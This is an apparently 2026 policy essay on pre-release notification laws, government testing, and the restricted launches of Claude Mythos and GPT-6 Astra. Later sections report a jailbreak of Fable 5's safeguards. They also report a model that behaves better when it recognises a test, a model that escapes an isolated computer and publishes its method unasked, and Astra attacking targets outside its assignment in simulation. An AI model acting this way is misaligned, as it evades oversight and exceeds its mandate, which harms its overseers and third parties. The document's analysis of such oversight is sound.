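OpenAI was right to test gpt-oss more heavily than an update it could reverse. The two launches also needed different tests, because a test for weapons skills would not detect sycophancy, or vice versa. Weapons tests measure rare abilities, such as knowing how to grow a pathogen, that could help a few people kill thousands. Sycophancy tests measure whether a chatbot agrees too readily. That is a small change in manner, but it can do a lot of harm when hundreds of millions of people receive it within two days.

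A serious argument against reviewing every update is that it can delay the repair of a bad one. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and users would have had the flattering model for longer if a committee had needed to meet first. Reviewers who have to read about hundreds of trivial adjustments will also start skimming, and may miss an important one.

The argument against fully reviewing every adjustment is strong, but it is weaker against a short check of every major update. Five major updates in a little under a year is about one every ten weeks, which a few experienced testers could handle. OpenAI already merges many small adjustments into one model before launch, so reviewers could examine the merged model, where the flattery appeared. Engineers could restore an earlier version without approval, and make emergency fixes that are reviewed the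 next day. Weapons specialists would be needed only if quick automated tests suggested that the model's abilities had changed.

OpenAI could also release updates more slowly, starting with a small share of users. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was five million people, enough to reveal even fairly rare problems before an update reached everyone else. A slower release would have helped in this case only if staff had also read users' comments about the model and some of its answers, because OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and the ratings had been reassuring.

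## When the law requires regulators to be told, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, no American law required the company to tell a public authority first. By December 2026, developers had to notify public bodies in the European Union and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers based the duty to notify mostly on training compute, which a developer can calculate before anyone knows what the model can do or how many people will use it.

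### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to require companies to tell the federal government if they were developing, or planned to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over their red-teaming results.

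The order did not require companies to get permission to release a model, but they would have had to tell the government about a large one while still planning to train it. The reporting threshold was high. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the amount that would have required a report.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it.

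### The European rules

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must do so even if it plans to argue that its model is an exception, which the Act allows.

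A developer can estimate training compute in advance with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need:

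6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the European threshold but only 36% of 10²⁶, the figure in Biden's order and the three state laws. The model would pass the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28% of its training. If training took 90 days, that would be day 25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission by day 39. In practice the duty would arise earlier, because a developer who had planned the training with this formula would already know that the model would pass 10²⁵.

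The Commission should therefore hear about a very large model well before its release, though it learns little from the notice about what the model will be able to do. The Act also lets the Commission add models below the threshold to the systemic-risk group, based on factors such as their size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once the developer makes it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure.

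None of the three state laws includes the number of users as a criterion. The European criteria do, but they only guide a decision by the Commission, and a developer doesn't have to send a notice when it reaches 10,000 business customers.

The Commission receives more detail under the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the developer's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version first. Google took 22 days to publish even a brief model card for Gemini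 2.5 Pro, a day longer than this extension would have allowed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused but must still obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require developers to restrict or withdraw a model, but they don't need the Commission's approval to launch one.

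### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley records in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

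All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any further training by the developer. The model in the example above would qualify only if its developer used more than 6.4 × 10²⁵ additional FLOP to improve it. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents.

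| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Due by release | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Public report on the model |
| Due on internal use | Risk summaries, normally quarterly | Risk summaries, normally quarterly | Risk summaries, normally quarterly |
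| Deadline after a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The public report must include details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer only has to publish the report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the launch, so a regulator may learn about a new model at the same time as the public.

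A limited release counts as deployment under these laws, because a developer deploys a model by making it available to any third party for use. Giving evaluators access doesn't count, so a developer can have outsiders test a model before having to report to anyone.

In California and New York, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it. On the normal schedule, a company could use a new model internally for almost three months before the state received a summary that covered it.

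All three laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The laws' risk assessments therefore wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave bad personal advice to millions of people.

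The definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves larger gaps. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under these provisions. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

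New York and Illinois start the 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so continuing to investigate doesn't delay the deadline. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This duty can apply before training begins, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts and includes no information about the model.

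Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

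### Amendments and enforcement

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The version of RAISE its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some model releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that developers would have had to test each frontier model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and the final law has no such test. Its maximum penalties are also lower than those in the original bill, which were $10 million and $30 million according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

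By the end of November 2026, New York had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new office called DIGIT, inside the state's financial regulator, will receive the reports. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman would not explain what the state would do to a company that failed to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also founded a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Without the centre, DIGIT would depend heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

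A $3 million penalty is small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. It is 0.015% of that revenue, while the European maximum of 3% would be $600 million.

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for stricter AI rules in California, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. Newsom had already signed laws to create a framework for independent safety assessors and a register of AI auditors, but the new recommendations were not yet law.

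The federal government may prevent the states from going much further. A White House order is meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

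### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it themselves, if the developer agrees. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The British institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

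Neither body can force a company to hand over a model or block its launch. According to Tam's *United States*, Congress was considering bills that would require evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. The institutes' influence therefore depends on companies giving them access early enough, which Google did not do with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

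Trump tried to make early access more routine with an order on 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). It asks developers for about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump was due to sign the 90-day version in May but delayed after objections from industry, including from his former adviser David Sacks. It also notes that the order, like Biden's, aimed to let the government see powerful models before the public did.

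Even a month is much longer than the few days OpenAI's own testers reportedly had for o3. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, but their support means less because the arrangement was voluntary.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

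The board committee could be the most useful part, but only if executives must notify it before each broad release. A committee that met quarterly to review an auditor's findings could still learn of a launch from social media, as Toner said OpenAI's directors did in 2022.

### Which triggers would have caught ChatGPT?

| Trigger | Can it apply before release? | Would it have caught ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
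| Compute | Yes, even before training starts | Very probably not |
| Revenue | Yes | No |
| Number of users | Not for a new product | Within days of launch, if set at a million or fewer |
| Dangerous capability | Yes, if the tests find it | No |
| Serious incident | Only for harm in testing or internal use | No |

OpenAI has not published the compute it used for GPT-3.5. It trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3.5 would have needed more than 30 times that compute to reach the European threshold and more than 300 times to reach the American one. Lawmakers could set a threshold low enough to include GPT-3, but then regulators would receive notices about many ordinary models.

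The revenue threshold in the state laws is a way to spare small companies and has little to do with danger. A start-up can reach a mass audience before it earns much, particularly if its product is free. In September 2022 Murati described $100 million as OpenAI's most-cited revenue goal, which is a fifth of the state laws' threshold for a large developer.

A capability trigger suits catastrophic risks best, because it depends on what the model can do. But developers mostly set the thresholds and run the tests themselves, so a regulator hears only about the dangers that developers recognise. ChatGPT would not have met a capability threshold, since much the same model had already been available through the API for eight months.

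Even with a compute threshold low enough to include GPT-3.5, the three state laws might not have required OpenAI to report ChatGPT, because they require a report only for a new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT was mainly a new way to use a model it already sold.

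Laws written to prevent mass deaths would have missed ChatGPT, but that isn't a serious failing, because the chatbot posed little risk of causing them. The gap matters more for harms like sycophancy, which grow with the audience. For those, lawmakers could require brief notice whenever a company offers a new AI product to anyone who wants to sign up, which would have covered ChatGPT, and a second notice when the product reaches a set number of users.

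### Should governments have to approve a release?

A regulator that receives a notice may have no power to act on it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency was right when the dangers were unclear, but that Claude Mythos had shown they were real. He wants rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

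Mandatory approval would have three advantages over the existing laws. A company could no longer launch a model at the same moment it published its reasons for doing so. A careful developer would no longer lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. A publicly accountable body would also weigh losses to everyone, while a company bears only part of them.

Amodei also sets out the case against regulating early. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules written in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a similar point in defence of the state laws. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that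 changes faster than detailed rules can.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on the quality of evidence. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft fail, but Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI. A regulator would have to approve or refuse a model using the same imperfect tests as its developer, and if approval required proof of safety, the regulator might have to refuse nearly every model.

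The cost of wrongly blocking safe releases can decide whether requiring approval is worthwhile. In an invented example, a regulator reviews 50 releases a year, two of which are dangerous. It blocks 80% of the dangerous releases and 5% of the safe ones, or on average 1.6 dangerous releases and 2.4 safe ones. If each blocked safe release costs $500 million, the total is $1.2 billion a year, and approval is worthwhile only if the average dangerous release would do more than $750 million in harm. If the regulator blocked 20% of the safe releases, that threshold would rise to $3 billion.

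Anthropic's draft federal bill is much narrower than a general approval requirement. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, would not be enough by itself. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

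Going through a judge would protect a developer from a president who wanted to punish it, but it might be slow, and a court could not retrieve weights that the developer had already published. The bill would also override some of the state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so Anthropic would gain a single set of national rules as well as a safer industry. Anthropic's gain is no reason to dismiss the proposal, but Congress should compare it with the laws it would replace.

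*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while governments are unsure what to require. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This is a sensible use of the current laws, but it works only if officials see the evidence in time to respond.

A limited power to delay a release is therefore easier to defend than a requirement that every model wait for approval. The law could require developers of the largest models to give a public testing body a month's access, instead of leaving them to decide whether to invite it, and let them launch at the end of the month unless a court ordered otherwise. The testers would need only to find strong evidence that a model was dangerous, not to prove that it was safe. The month would have to begin before any release,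 limited or public, and if the developer planned to release the weights, it would have to end before anyone outside the company could download them. The delay would still not restrict a company's existing use of a model on its own systems.

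## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra held back on test results, February to September 2026

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Its staff had been using the model for six weeks. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions after giving it the highest cyber rating in its safety framework. Both companies learned from tests that these models were significant, whereas OpenAI had learned how much ChatGPT mattered from the public's response to it.

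### What Anthropic saw in February

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than Anthropic's previous models. The company worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it introduced a 24-hour review, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments of the first usable version before other staff could connect it to their coding tools. The model passed, and Anthropic made it available internally on 24 February.

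Staff then found that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. It found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use and that the software's makers don't yet know about. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. The model also wrote exploits, or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for many of these flaws with little human help.

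Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described three examples of software flaws that developers had since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the computer.

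According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this ability to combine flaws worried Anthropic's security researchers most. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic built a formal test from 50 kinds of Firefox crash, with five attempts at each, and Mythos Preview did far better. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so success did not mean that the model could take over a fully protected browser.

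Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold Claude Mythos, because its thresholds covered weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not hacking. Executives therefore relied on their own judgement, as OpenAI's had with GPT-2. But Anthropic had working exploits as evidence, while OpenAI in 2019 could only imagine how its model might be misused. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) draws the same contrast.

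### The leak and the first users

In late March, a mistake in setting up Anthropic's web publishing system made a draft announcement of Mythos public before the company was ready. The draft described a new class of model, larger than Opus and far ahead of any other in cyber ability. It also said that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic was trying to make it more efficient before any general release. So safety, which Anthropic emphasised in April, was not the only obstacle to a public launch.

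Some outside organisations had already been using the model for several weeks. On 7 April Anthropic named 11 launch partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview to secure important software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The choice made sense because a repair to Windows or Linux also protects users who don't have access to Mythos. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

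The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do.

Anthropic had also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and government organisations were among the outside testers. Other authorities were less prepared. Mozur and Satariano, in a report listed in the *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, described emergency responses by central banks and intelligence agencies around the world.

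The restrictions may have failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The blog Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to the model that day. A limited release to more than 50 organisations relies on each of them, and all their contractors, to protect their access.

### How the public got Fable 5

Anthropic had said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. On 9 June it released a successor to everyone as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to existing partners as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

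Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the case for releasing it depended entirely on the safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards.

The main safeguard was a set of misuse classifiers that blocked many requests Anthropic knew were probably harmless, so a user who tricked them a little would be more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous. As a result, programmers found that Fable 5 refused some ordinary work.

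Anthropic had not told users about all the limits. It withdrew some of the hidden ones a day after the launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Hidden limits also make independent testing less reliable, because a tester who doesn't know about a limit may mistake it for a weakness in the model.

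### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

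Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards and made it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks many kinds of harmful behaviour, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

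Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

If those results are right, the trick added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic chose and ran the comparison, and officials could not have known on 12 June whether the trick would also work for more dangerous requests. Export controls were a poor remedy either way, because American criminals could have used the trick as easily as foreign ones.

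Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. A patient attacker could still occasionally get a request through, but Anthropic said the reply would not be detailed enough to help.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it first was reasonable because Anthropic knew who was using it.

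Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's trick would have scored low on at least the first measure.

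Export controls led to Fable 5's withdrawal within hours, although no American AI law let the government withdraw a model. They worked only because Fable 5 was a hosted product that Anthropic could still switch off.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the next threshold, "Critical". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

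OpenAI was right to act before it was certain, because staff would otherwise have gone on using the model under weaker controls while the testers worked. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. It said that subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans and API customers would get access over the following days. A "Critical" rating therefore affected who could use which abilities but did not prevent the model's release.

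| Model | Who could use it | Protection against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Cybersecurity use only, with monitoring but no blocking |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone | Classifiers that blocked harmful and many doubtful requests |
| Mythos 5, June | Existing partners | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5 |
| Astra with full cyber abilities, September | A small group of testers | Restricted access |
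| Astra as generally sold, September | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers | Refusal of advanced cyber requests |

OpenAI also planned to widen access and loosen the cyber restrictions through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Later in September it shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

Both companies ended up giving the public a powerful model that refuses to hack and a few vetted users one that doesn't. This is sensible as long as the public model keeps refusing, because customers gain little from a dangerous ability they can't use. But Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, so a developer that sells a "Critical" model has to expect jailbreaks and be ready to respond quickly.

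### What the British tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and has had to keep making its tests harder. It started with questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. It then built cyber ranges, simulated networks of several computers where a model has to find its own way through a chain of weaknesses to a final goal.

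In its April report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" when cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

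The results show that the model could complete these attacks, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. A model that succeeds in six of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 26% and 88%. For three successes, the range is about 7% to 65%.

The difference between the versions matters more for a release decision. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some outsiders tested an early version, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one in April. According to the system card, an early version failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, within the testers' compute limit. About five weeks after the launch, the institute announced that the newer version had completed it. Anyone who treated the earlier failure as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated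 the version that partners were already using.

For Astra, the institute used a simulation to test whether the model would attack targets it had not been told to attack. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people will install. Astra completed one on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

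The 29.2% figure is a warning about what Astra might do if the classifiers failed, or if OpenAI loosened the restrictions for vetted users as planned. It doesn't predict how often customers would see such an attack, because they used Astra with the classifiers on.

### Real networks defend themselves

The system card listed features that the outside testers' ranges lacked, such as active defences and thorough monitoring. On a real network, software or staff may notice an intruder and cut off access, and a long attack gives them many chances to do so.

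Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time on an undefended network. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching it at each step, it would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³²), so its success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, the rate would still be about 43%.

So the British results are weak evidence of how a bank with a good security team would fare, and better evidence for a small company with none. The bank is still at risk, because an attacker can easily keep trying unless the defenders learn from the failed attempts and close the gaps.

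The tests could also have underestimated Mythos. The outside testers found it kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

### Tests that the models outgrew

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model solved every puzzle on every attempt. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much about its strongest models from the test.

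A simple formula, used in school examinations as well as in AI testing, shows why:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. On a task of difficulty 0, a model with ability 4 succeeds 98.2% of the time and one with ability 6 succeeds 99.8% of the time, so the two look almost identical. On a task of difficulty 5, they succeed 27% and 73% of the time, respectively.

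Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several older tests, and sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that scores on many of those tests were close to the maximum, and that the early version of Mythos had also confused the comparison. New, harder tests showed a large gap between the two models in writing exploits.

The highest achievable score on a test may be well below 100%. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them could be exploited in the required way. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 60% has exploited about 92% of the vulnerabilities it could have. A developer who doesn't know this might think the model has much more room to improve on the test than it does.

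Harder tests solve the problem only temporarily. In June, CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks, still showed differences between models, with Mythos 5 succeeding 37% of the time, Mythos Preview 29% and Opus 4.8 17%. When no available test is hard enough to show such differences, developers have to rely more on reports from staff who have used the model, which Anthropic called "inherently subjective".

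### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may not mention its suspicion, so Anthropic also used a tool that translates Mythos Preview's internal activity into words. In one test, a user of an invented black-market website asked the model to help buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote only about the danger of nuclear weapons, but the tool's translation of its internal activity described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

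Anthropic found unspoken signs of this kind in about 29% of the conversations in its main behavioural tests. It found them in only seven of about 2,700 replies in 465 transcripts of real programming work by its staff. The model could evidently tell some tests from ordinary work, though the tool can be wrong.

To see whether recognising a test affected the results, researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with that recognition. An early version of Mythos Preview then misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Even so, it still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without this change.

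A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when assessing its skills than when assessing its conduct. A model can't complete a 32-step attack just because it knows it is being tested, although it could deliberately fail one. Astra's unrequested attacks are harder to interpret. If Astra recognised the simulation, it may have done things it would not do on a real network, or it may have been more restrained than usual.

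Tests can also mislead because they are too short. Mythos Preview had passed its 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model was told in a researcher's test to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where most of this behaviour occurred.

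### Were the warnings marketing?

In December 2026 the blog Tech Trenches argued that AI companies keep issuing warnings close to product launches and fundraising. Its account starts with GPT-2, which a team under Amodei built at OpenAI, and continues through Mythos to Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. The blog's author admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate.

The dates are weak evidence. A company that launches something or raises money every three weeks is always within 11 days of doing one or the other, so even honest warnings would fall close to a launch or a fundraise. One of the blog's examples, an essay that Amodei published ten days before a launch, is within that range.

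Test results suggest that the claims about Mythos were true. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Developers had supplied some of the scores, but results from the British institute, which had nothing to sell, support the same conclusion.

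The evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward is strongest for writing exploits and much less clear for finding vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. In curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Anthropic's announcement treated the two skills as one leap, which made the advance sound broader than the evidence supports.

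thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that a false claim would have backfired quickly, because Anthropic had given the model to the world's largest technology and security companies. That is a good argument against an outright invention. It is weaker against exaggeration, since partners who had received free credits and early access had little reason to complain.

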